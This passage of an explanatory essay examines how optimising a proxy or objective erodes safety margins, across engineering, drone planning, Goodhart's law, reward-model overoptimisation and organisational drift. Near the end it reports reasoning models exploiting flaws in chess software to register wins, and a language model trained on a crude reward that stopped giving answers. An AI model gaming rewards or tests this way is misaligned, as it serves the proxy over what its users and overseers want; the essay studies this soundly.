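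This result shows that, in these problems, a safety margin could be restored with very little loss in the objective. It also shows how small a gain can lead an optimiser to remove one. Premise 1 requires only that keeping the margin makes the objective worse to some degree, and here a gain of under 1 per cent was enough.

*Robust Linear Optimization*, a chapter by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski in a software manual, gives a small example in which a drug company can extract an active ingredient from either of two raw materials. The second is 0.05 per cent cheaper per gram of ingredient, but its ingredient content can be 2 per cent above or below the stated value, compared with 0.5 per cent for the first. The ordinary linear program leaves out this variation, so its solution is to buy only the second material, with a predicted profit of $8,820. Half the time the material is too weak for the planned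 output, and the profit drops to $6,929. The rest of the time it is stronger than expected, but the company earns nothing extra because its planned output is fixed. The average profit is about 11 per cent below the prediction. A plan that allows for the variation uses the first material and guarantees a profit of $8,295.

Protecting against errors sometimes requires a larger sacrifice in performance. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed an antenna made of 40 rings, choosing how strongly to amplify each ring's signal so that the antenna would be sensitive in one range of directions and as insensitive as possible in the others. The optimal design had an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018, on a scale where the wanted signal is about 1. When random errors of up to 0.1 per cent affected the amplification, the unwanted sensitivity rose to between 97 and 536. A robust design kept it near 0.065 under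 the same errors. But that is 3.6 times the original design's level without errors, so an engineer who could control the amplification perfectly would do much better with the original.

### Buckling modes that coincide

Structural engineers have met this problem. A slender part under compression can fail by buckling, or suddenly bending out of shape, often at a stress the material could easily withstand. Each pattern in which a part can buckle is called a *buckling mode*. A thin-walled tube, for instance, can bow along its whole length (overall buckling), or its walls can ripple while the tube stays straight (local buckling).

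In *Dangers of structural optimization* (1974), Thompson and Hunt warned that designing for minimum weight tends to make several buckling modes occur at the same load. If a tube would bow at 100 kilonewtons (kN) but its walls would ripple only at 150 kN, the walls resist rippling more than they need to, and a designer can rearrange the metal to raise the bowing load. The improvement ends when the two loads are equal and both buckling limits have become active constraints. Coinciding modes can interact, so that tiny imperfections in the tube's shape sharply reduce its strength.

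#### A square tube worked through

A designer is choosing the width b of a square aluminium tube that is 3 metres long and free to pivot at both ends. The amount of metal is fixed, so a wider tube must have thinner walls. The overall buckling load is proportional to b², because metal far from the centre line resists bending better. The local buckling load is proportional to 1/b⁴, because wide, thin walls ripple easily. If the tube's cross-section contains 899 mm² of metal, the two loads are equal, at about 115 kN, when the tube is 100 mm wide and its walls are 2.25 mm thick. Every other width has a lower predicted strength.

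A real tube is never perfectly straight. Suppose its middle is out of line by a small distance δ.

1. Compression increases the bow. Under a load P, its size is δ / (1 − P/P_E), where P_E is the overall buckling load.
2. The bow puts extra compression on the wall on its inner side. The stress there is the average stress multiplied by 1 + (3δ/b) / (1 − P/P_E).
3. When this stress reaches the local buckling stress, the inner wall ripples and keeps only about 40 per cent of its stiffness.
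4. The weakened tube can no longer resist bending under the load it carries, and it collapses.

Let r be the real strength as a fraction of the predicted strength. When the two buckling loads are equal, the steps above give

(1 − r)² = (3δ/b) · r, so for small bows r ≈ 1 − √(3δ/b)

The loss of strength grows roughly with the square root of the bow, so small imperfections have a disproportionately large effect. A bow of 0.1 mm, or 1/30,000 of the length, reduces strength by 5 per cent. A bow of 1 mm reduces it by 16 per cent, and a bow of 3 mm by 26 per cent.

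The same calculation for other widths, using the same amount of metal and a 3 mm bow, shows where the loss is greatest.

| Width | Wall thickness | Predicted strength | Strength with a 3 mm bow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 mm | 2.50 mm | 93 kN | 85 kN | 9% |
| 95 mm | 2.37 mm | 104 kN | 88 kN | 16% |
| 100 mm | 2.25 mm | 115 kN | 85 kN | 26% |
| 105 mm | 2.14 mm | 95 kN | 78 kN | 18% |

The predicted optimum loses the most strength. The 95 mm tube is predicted to be 10 per cent weaker than that optimum but is slightly stronger in reality, and the 90 mm tube, predicted to be 19 per cent weaker, is about as strong as the optimum.

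The table shows that the 100 mm tube is still close to the best choice for a tube with a 3 mm bow. Optimisation has therefore produced a good design, but the model overstates its strength by more than a third. The tube will hold at 80 kN, but an engineer who trusts the calculation and loads it to 110 kN will destroy it. Adding the bow to the model and optimising again gives a width of about 95 mm. The new design is then exposed to whatever the improved model still leaves out, such as dents in the walls.

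Thompson, Tulk and Walker reported laboratory tests of the same interaction in *An experimental study of imperfection-sensitivity in the interactive buckling of stiffened plates* (1976). They tested stiffened panels, which are flat sheets with ribs attached. Such panels are common in aircraft, ships and bridges. When a panel's overall and local buckling loads were close, small initial deflections reduced the load at which the panel failed. The tests support the mechanism, but they cannot show how often it causes failures in service, where designers usually add safety factors.

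#### Loads that the model leaves out

A structure can also be fragile because the optimiser has removed parts that the stated problem did not need. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a cantilever arm from thin bars, making it as stiff as possible for a given weight under one specified load. When they applied a different load only 1 per cent as strong, the arm's compliance, a measure of how much it gives way, was 17 times as high as under the specified load.

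The bars that would have resisted the small load contributed nothing under the specified one, so the optimiser had used their weight elsewhere. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski redesigned the arm to withstand unplanned loads of up to 10 per cent of the main one, its compliance under the main load rose by only 0.24 per cent. Under the worst permitted load, the new arm had a compliance of 1.003, while the original arm's exceeded 3,360. The original calculation had left out a load, though every number in it was correct.

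### Errors that make a planner cautious

The simulated planner in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* stalled when its distance readings were noisy and broke its limits when it had the wrong speed. The full set of tests shows more clearly when each happens.

With exact readings, the planner reached the goal and stayed at least 0.67 units from the obstacle. With readings from a small neural network trained on the whole workspace, it also reached the goal and stayed 0.68 units from the obstacle. With the same kind of network trained only on the half of the workspace to the left of the obstacle, so that it had to extrapolate to the rest, the planner never got closer than 3.3 units to the goal. With random noise in the readings, it stopped 3.9 units short of the goal and stayed a full unit from the obstacle, further than it needed to.

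A likely explanation is that the planner judges a route by its worst step. One pessimistic reading is enough to rule out an eight-step route, and eight noisy readings will often include one. The optimiser's curse comes from taking the best of many noisy estimates, but here the noise enters through the worst of several, which biases the result towards caution. The wrong speed did not add this caution, because the planner checked the distances correctly but for positions the robot would never occupy.

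The caution also depended on the robot being able to stand still safely. In another test, the robot had momentum and started 1.6 units from the obstacle, with exact readings. At a starting speed of 1.4, it could stop within 0.8 units, and it steered around the obstacle. At 2.0, it needed about 1.7 units to stop, and it hit the obstacle. Even a drone waiting in the air is using up its battery, so a planner that rejects every doubtful route is safe only if rejecting them all leaves it somewhere safe.

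Results were also mixed on a harder task, in which a simulated robot pushes a block past an obstacle and along a lane. The researchers gave the planner exact information, then replaced it with learned predictions from camera images. When avoiding the obstacle had priority over keeping to the lane, the share of time spent violating the obstacle limit rose from 0.5 to 10.4 per cent. When the lane had priority, violations of the lane limit fell from 10.3 to 3.2 per cent. An older method that puts safety before the task kept both kinds of violation below 2 per cent even with the learned predictions, but it left the block about 105 pixels from its target instead of 21.

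### Margins in laser printing

*AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) provides a more direct comparison between plain optima and optima with a margin. It studies metal printers that build steel parts by melting thin layers of powder with a laser, whose power and speed the user chooses. Too little energy leaves the pool of molten metal too shallow to bond with the layer below, while too much makes it deep and narrow, which can trap pores. The laser also throws out droplets of metal, called spatter, which land on the powder and cause defects later.

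The optimiser had to minimise spatter while keeping the melt pool in the stable range. In the model, less energy means less spatter until the pool becomes too shallow, so the search moves towards that limit. The researchers compared the plain optimum with a margin-aware one for 17 requests. In 12 of them, the plain optimum put the pool within 10 micrometres of the depth at which bonding fails, which is 137 micrometres in the model. The margin-aware optimum had to stay at least 15 micrometres from that limit and set distances from the other limits.

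The researchers tested the settings by varying power and speed at random, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and counting how often the model still classed the result as good.

| Test | Plain optimum, median chance of staying good | Margin-aware optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2% variation in power and speed | 94% | 100% |
| The same, plus an assumed 5% error in predicted pool shape | 80% | 96% |
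| The same variation, plus shape errors as large as those found in cross-validation | 72% | 91% |

The margin-aware settings held up better in every test, and their advantage was larger when the errors were larger. However, they worsened the result much more than protection did in the NETLIB problems. Among the 12 requests whose optimum moved, spatter increased by 5 to 40 per cent. For one further request, no setting satisfied the margins.

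In the remaining 5 of the 17 requests, the plain optimum already met every margin, so not every optimum is fragile. One of these requests called for a deeper melt pool, which moved the solution about 100 micrometres away from the bonding limit. That requirement happened to preserve the margin, as the farthest customer did for the drone, so adding a buffer would have gained the user nothing.

A bigger margin was not always safer either. In one request, a depth margin of 10 micrometres raised the chance of staying good from 77 to 96 per cent, under both kinds of assumed error. When the researchers asked for more than 30 micrometres, the optimiser met the larger margin by moving to the other side of the stable range, close to the limit for pores, and the chance fell to between 90 and 92 per cent.

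All of these probabilities come from simulations with the same model that was used to choose the settings. The test therefore covers errors in the machine and in the predicted pool shape, but not errors in the limits. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani set the limit for pores at a depth of 1.25 times the pool's width, while published values range from 1.0 to 2.2. Raising this limit from 1.0 to 1.5 enlarges the stable range from 6 to 29 per cent of all the settings they modelled. The optimum for the deeper melt pool has a depth-to-width ratio of about 1.13, so it meets the required margin of 0.10 under their limit. If pores start to form at 1.0, the same setting is past the limit.

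## When the objective leaves the margin out

In the examples so far, the optimiser had a written limit, even if it was in the wrong place. Often, though, the margin appears in neither the constraints nor the objective. The optimiser then maximises a *proxy*, a measurable objective that people use in place of what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if the objective depends on only some of a system's variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a problem if people care about any of them.

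The word "often" matters because an optimiser changes a variable only if the change improves the score. Software that maximises the distance a drone flies gains nothing by changing the drone's colour, and it scores better if the motor stays in good condition, since a worn motor shortens flights. But it can increase the distance by using the reserve charge. Russell's remark therefore applies mainly to things that compete with the proxy for a shared resource, as safety margins usually do.

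An AI system may infer that people value the margin and still use it up. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) recalls an old worry about a robot told to clean a room that knocks down a house of cards, unaware that anyone cares about it. Language models can now infer that somebody probably does care, but Dragan worries that developers have no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the target that training optimises. Premise 2 is about the value the objective gives the margin, so the knowledge does not help unless it is part of the objective.

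### Attributes that compete for one resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when an incomplete proxy does harm. It has these parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. True utility U rises with every attribute.
- The attributes share a limited resource. A state is affordable if its cost C is at most zero, and C also rises with every attribute.
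- Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.
- The optimiser changes the state step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

A drone with two attributes shows how the parts fit together. Let x be the distance flown on one charge and y the charge left on landing, both in kilometres. The battery is the shared resource, so x + y ≤ 100, and the floor for y is zero. The company's proxy is x. Because the battery's true range varies, a smaller reserve means more crashes. Suppose crashes cost an average of 100 units per flight when there is no reserve, and that each extra 5 km of reserve halves this cost. True utility is then

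U = x − 100 · 2^(−y/5)

| Distance flown (proxy) | Reserve | Expected crash cost | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 40 km | 0.4 | 59.6 |
| 70 km | 30 km | 1.6 | 68.4 |
| 80 km | 20 km | 6.3 | 73.8 |
| 90 km | 10 km | 25 | 65 |
| 95 km | 5 km | 50 | 45 |
| 100 km | 0 km | 100 | 0 |

The proxy improves in every row. True utility also improves up to about 81 km, so a company that raised the distance from 60 to 80 km would have good evidence that the proxy works. Raising it another 20 km, to 100 km, would eliminate the whole value of the service.

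Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in four steps that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the objective omits has its lowest possible value in that state.

1. Suppose that an omitted attribute is above its floor in the final state.
2. Lower it slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on this attribute, and the cost falls.
3. Spend the saving on an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state is affordable and has a higher proxy score.
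4. The supposed final state was therefore not the best one under the proxy.

This exchange continues until the omitted attribute cannot fall any further, whereas the similar exchange in the linear programs stopped at a written limit once it had removed the slack.

The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Setting each attribute to 5 gives a true utility of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, the optimiser raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, which gives a true utility of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled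 off and then fell quickly. It also ended below its starting value for every other pair of attributes used as the proxy.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

True utility can still rise when an omitted attribute falls to its floor, since the gains elsewhere may be worth more than the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition under which true utility must eventually fall. They require that, for any utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is *compact*. Roughly, this means that repeatedly changing the world in one direction eventually leads to states that are infeasible or worse than u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

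Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. The paper defines the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true utility it adds per unit of resource. For the drone, the sensitivity of distance is always 1. The sensitivity of the reserve is 0.05 when 40 km are left, 1 when 19 km are left and 13.9 when nothing is left. Converting reserve into distance therefore raises true utility until 19 km are left and lowers it after that, but the proxy rises by the same amount per kilometre throughout.

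In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it shows only that optimisation would do harm if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. In his example, two attributes x and y satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither can fall below zero, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. The optimiser ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Compactness holds wherever the optimiser starts, but this result is worse than a start at (3, 3), with utility 6, and slightly better than a start at (2, 2), with utility 4.

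The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose an insurer guarantees that the drone company's true utility will never fall below −1,000. The flights in the table keep their values, and optimising distance still reduces true utility from 59.6 to zero. But the condition now fails, because every feasible state has a utility of at least −1,000 and the attributes can fall without limit across those states.

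Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. At the proxy's optimum all omitted attributes are at their floors, so it cannot be the true optimum. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

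The drone can meet both conditions, one or neither, depending on the floor. Suppose the company starts with 60 km flights, which have a true utility of 59.6, and the firmware forces the drone to land with a certain reserve.

| Reserve forced by firmware | Flight chosen by the proxy | True utility | Best available | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 km | 0 | 73.8 | Both |
| 15 km | 85 km | 72.5 | 73.8 | Minimal Balance only |
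| 25 km | 75 km | 71.9 | 71.9 | Neither |

If the firmware forces a reserve of 15 km, maximising distance gives a slightly imperfect flight that is still much better than the starting point. If it forces 25 km, maximising distance also maximises true utility among the available flights. The firmware's floor works like a written limit with a buffer behind it, and the company can then safely leave the reserve out of its objective.

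Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since it states that losing the omitted attribute would be worse than the present. It is still useful because a company can check whether things would be worse than today if that attribute fell as far as it can. Both conditions concern only where optimisation ends. As Neth acknowledges, they do not show how soon the harm begins. In this example, an optimiser that stops at 80 km does no harm.

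### Kinds of Goodhart failure

The general name for this problem is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. A popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that affect margins differently.

- *Regressional* failure comes from noise and is the optimiser's curse again. A company that buys the battery with the highest reading flies with less margin than it intended.
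- *Extremal* failure happens when the proxy and the goal agree over the usual range and part company beyond it. Distance is a good guide to the drone's true utility up to about 81 km and a bad one after that. This failure uses up the margin directly, because the extra score comes out of the reserve.
- *Causal* failure happens when somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Suppose healthy batteries run cool, and a manager responds by fitting fans to all of them. The temperature readings improve while the batteries stay as they were. The margin shrinks only if the company then trusts the readings and schedules longer flights.
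- *Adversarial* failure requires another party with its own aims. If the company pays its supplier according to range on a test bench, the supplier can tune batteries for the bench and save money on cold-weather performance. That saving comes out of the drone's margin in winter.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes the extremal mechanism and explains where the extra score comes from. It does not cover a company that pays for a noisy measurement or is tricked by a supplier, although the same company may have several of these problems at once.

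### Errors with heavy tails

The damage from hard selection depends partly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Let G be the true goal, M the proxy and ξ = M − G the error. Selecting harder means keeping only the options whose proxy score is above a higher threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends critically on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law from a strong one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a benign form in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

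| Form | What happens as selection gets harder |
|---|---|
| Benign | The proxy becomes less informative, but the selected options still approach the best possible G |
| Weak | The correlation between M and G among the selected options falls to zero, so further selection is useless |
| Strong | The average G of the selected options falls, so further selection is harmful |

A small calculation shows why the tails matter. Suppose G is normally distributed across the available options, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error to G. The error follows either a normal distribution or the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution from the battery example, with a standard deviation of 1.73 in both cases.

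| Proxy score of the chosen option | Expected G, normal error | Expected G, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

With normal errors, a higher score always indicates a better option. With heavy-tailed errors, a moderately high score does too, but a score of 20 almost certainly comes from a huge error and is weak evidence of how well the option meets the goal. A score above 10 occurs about once in 900 options with heavy-tailed errors, compared with once in 3.5 million with normal ones. A company that judged its proxy on scores of up to 4 would see little sign of this problem.

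In this example, the error is independent of the goal, so the chosen option is on average at least as good as one picked at random. The chosen option can be worse on average than a random one only if large errors tend to come with poor results on the goal. This happens with the drone's longest flights, which score well because they use up the reserve.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. Human preferences are complex, so a proxy leaves many dimensions unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. Avoiding the strong form would require the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely. They add that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and measure the error against it.

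Maier and colleagues point out that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. An error that nobody can measure might have a thin tail, so their argument about ignorance gives developers a reason to be careful about optimising much harder than before, but does not establish that harm is the most likely result. The tail also matters only if the system searches enough answers to reach it. A system that compares ten answers will rarely encounter an error that occurs once in a million.

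### Reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect in language models involve *reward models*, which are neural networks that predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model serves as a proxy for human judgement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They optimised either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

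The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For small d, the α term dominates and the true reward rises. Under the best-of-n formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, summarise the same pattern for reinforcement learning, where true reward rises, peaks and then declines while the proxy score continues to improve.

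The drone's true utility follows a curve of the same shape, but the experiment did not identify an omitted attribute or a shared resource. It also measured how one neural network's scores diverge from another's. Human judgement can itself be a poor proxy. Dragan describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere that used tasks with a known correct reward. Training on human feedback raised the ratings that evaluators gave, but actual performance got worse, apparently because the answers became harder to evaluate.

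### A language model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk provide a more recent example in which the resource is easy to identify. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on an answer's length and how many legal citations and legal terms it contained, not on whether it was correct. They limited each response to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and instructed the model to put its yes or no at the end.

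| Result on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

Near the start of training, the average response was 136 tokens long, about 120 below the 256-token limit. The reward did not account for those spare tokens, although the final answer needed some of them. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than fits within the limit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, and most reached the limit before giving the answer.

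Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is an optimal policy under a reward of this kind. The proof assumes that the model can write equally long and elaborate text whether or not it gives an answer, so a long response with an answer scores just as well as one without. The token limit then favours leaving the answer out, because each token spent on it is one fewer for rewarded text. This matches the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which an optimiser drives down an attribute left out of the objective because that attribute competes for a resource.

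During training, the researchers also tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed close to zero while the proxy score climbed from −0.5 to +1.7. Anyone watching only the average true reward would have missed the collapse. On the test questions, it would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.03, because a model that guesses and a model that says nothing both score about zero.

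The experiment has clear limits, since the model was only guessing at the start and had little legal skill to lose. The reward was also much cruder than a learned reward model and omitted correctness. After training, a higher share of the model's answers were correct, but it gave only about 35 answers, and the share fell on a smaller set of questions. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of tokens, and they suggest retesting it with a higher limit.

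More capable models have exploited proxies without any special training. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to win against a chess program. After inferring that the opponent was too strong to beat legally, the models often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. The recorded result was a reasonable proxy for good chess as long as playing well was the only way to win.

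### When a proxy is safe to optimise

All of these failures require the proxy to be badly wrong about some option the optimiser can choose. If the proxy is never badly wrong, optimisation can do only limited harm, however powerful the optimiser is. Suppose the proxy M and the true goal G differ by at most ε on every available policy. Let π_M be the policy that scores highest on M and π_G the policy that scores highest on G.

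1. G(π_M) ≥ M(π_M) − ε, because the proxy overstates the value of π_M by at most ε.
2. M(π_M) ≥ M(π_G), because no policy has a higher proxy score than π_M.
3. M(π_G) ≥ G(π_G) − ε, because the proxy understates the value of π_G by at most ε.

Together, these give

G(π_M) ≥ G(π_G) − 2ε

Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε compared with optimising the goal. The loss can be the full 2ε. If two routes are worth 10 and 8 and ε is 1, the proxy may score both at 9, and the optimiser may choose the route worth 8.

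The bound excludes large errors, so it does not depend on how many policies the optimiser searches or how the errors are distributed. It is the strongest reply to the argument that enough optimisation always ruins a proxy. But it limits only the loss of true utility. If G puts little value on a reserve, the optimiser may remove the whole reserve and still stay within the bound.

The error bound ε has to hold for every flight the planner can choose. Suppose the drone company checks its distance proxy on flights of 60 to 80 km and correctly finds that the proxy overstates true utility by between 0.4 and 6.3 units. It sets ε at 6.3 and expects to lose at most 12.6 units. That is correct if the planner can choose only those flights. If the planner can choose any distance up to 100 km, it chooses 100 km, which the company didn't test. The error there is 100 units, and the company loses 73.8 units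 compared with the best flight.

Testing a random sample of the available policies would help, but not enough. If 3,000 randomly chosen policies all have small errors, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the available policies has a large error. Among a million policies, that could still leave almost a thousand with large errors, and because of the optimiser's curse, the optimiser is much more likely than a random test to pick one of them. A small average error is not enough either, because a single extreme error among a million policies hardly affects the average but can still determine which policy the optimiser picks.

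A further problem for AI developers is that systems meet situations unlike those in their tests. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise insects partly from the leaves behind them. It can do well on ordinary photographs and fail when an insect appears against another background. Some systems also change the conditions they were tested under. A recommender system, for instance, gradually alters what its users want to watch, so an error measured on last year's users may not apply to this year's.

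The bound is easiest to establish when the list of options is short. A dispatcher who chooses among ten routes can have a pilot fly each one and measure all ten errors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify another case, in which the optimiser cannot change the omitted attributes. If the proxy is true utility with those attributes held at their present values, it equals true utility in every state the optimiser can reach, so ε is zero.

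For the drone, this would mean fixing the reserve at its present 40 km. Maximising distance could then never leave the company worse off, but flights would stay at 60 km and the company would miss the improvement available at 81 km. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by regularly changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most and least, while the others stay fixed. Under their assumptions, this process reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that somebody would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that people rely on proxies because they usually can't do this.

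## How repeated success wears margins down in organisations

In the cases covered in the last three sections, somebody wrote down an objective and a procedure searched for the best score. People's small adjustments to their everyday work can also use up a safety margin, although nobody designs them as a search.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, who described how workplaces migrate towards the limit of safety, began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records prompted him to extend his work from the machinery to its operators, then to planners and managers, and finally to regulators. His 1997 model represents all the ways an organisation could do its work as an area with three boundaries.

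- *Economic failure*: beyond this boundary the work costs more than the organisation can afford.
- *Unacceptable workload*: beyond this one the staff have more to do than they can manage.
- *Unacceptable performance*: beyond this one the work is no longer safe, and if nobody can reverse the step, an accident may follow.

People have a lot of freedom inside this area, because no set of instructions settles every detail. Rasmussen notes that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly. The way people work therefore varies from day to day, which he compares to the random jostling of gas molecules. On its own, this variation would not move the organisation in any particular direction. But managers press for lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it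 away from overload. Both pressures tend to push the work towards the safety boundary. Competition strengthens the pressure on costs, in shipping and aviation as much as among AI developers.

*Defence in depth*, the practice of protecting a system with several independent safeguards, can hide this movement. Suppose one drone battery in 100 has a fault that would bring the drone down. A pre-flight check catches nine faulty batteries in ten, and an alarm that forces an early landing catches nine in ten of the rest, so the drone crashes once in 10,000 flights. If mechanics in a hurry skip the check, the rate rises to one in 1,000, but there is still a 90 per cent chance that the next 100 flights all land safely. Dispatchers tired of false alarms could switch off the alarm instead, with equally little visible effect. If the mechanics skip the check and the dispatchers switch off the alarm, the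 drone crashes once in 100 flights, although each group believes that the other's safeguard is still working.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. The ferry was less stable because a shipyard had added equipment, lorry companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and it carried too many passengers. Separately, managers had moved it to a route with a different kind of berth and put the crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure had changed. These people worked in different departments or companies, and none of them could see the state of all the safeguards. Rasmussen concludes that if one "root cause" had been absent, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

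*Going Solid*, an article that applies Rasmussen's model to hospitals, stresses that the model describes how organisations behave, not how they should behave. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the model into a computer simulation using system dynamics, a method that represents a system as quantities that rise, fall and influence one another. In various scenarios, pressure for better performance shifted the boundary of what the organisation accepted, until it operated at very high risk of catastrophic failure. The simulation shows that the forces Rasmussen described are enough to produce drift, but not how strong they are in real companies, because the modellers supplied them.

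### What a run of safe flights proves

People inside a drifting organisation can usually point to a good safety record. To see how much such a record proves, suppose each trial has the same chance p of failure, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

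The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After 100 safe flights the bound is about 3 per cent, so a company that has never lost a drone may still have a crash rate of three in 100.

The bound also holds only if conditions stay the same. Suppose the drone's true range again varies around 100 km with a standard deviation of 5 km. The operator starts with flights of 85 km and adds 1 km after every 100 safe flights.

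| Distance flown | Crash rate | Chance that 100 flights all land safely | Chance of no crash since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 km | 0.13% | 87% | 87% |
| 86 km | 0.26% | 77% | 68% |
| 87 km | 0.47% | 63% | 42% |
| 88 km | 0.82% | 44% | 19% |
| 89 km | 1.4% | 25% | 5% |
| 90 km | 2.3% | 10% | 0.5% |

If 100 companies did this, about five would be lucky enough to complete the flights at 89 km without a crash, and they would have the best records in the industry for their distances. Each would have made 500 safe flights and might calculate an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, on its crash rate. But its real crash rate at the next distance, 90 km, would be 2.3 per cent. Only 100 of the 500 flights were at 89 km, and none were at 90 km.

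After investigating the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, which gives an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the chance of loss per flight, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even at the engineers' figure, there was a 79 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row. To support the managers' figure at the same confidence level, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

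### An aircraft part that went longer without grease

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker calls an organisation's slow movement towards the edge of safety "drift into failure", and considers it the greatest remaining risk in aerospace. His main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A nut that moved up and down a long screw controlled the angle of the aircraft's horizontal tail. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wore down, and when it failed the pilots could no longer control the aircraft's pitch.

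The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. When wear after a year of flying was higher than expected, it also recommended measuring the play between nut and screw every 3,600 hours, but both intervals then grew longer.

| Year | Hours between greasings | Hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's advice, 1960s | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
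| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

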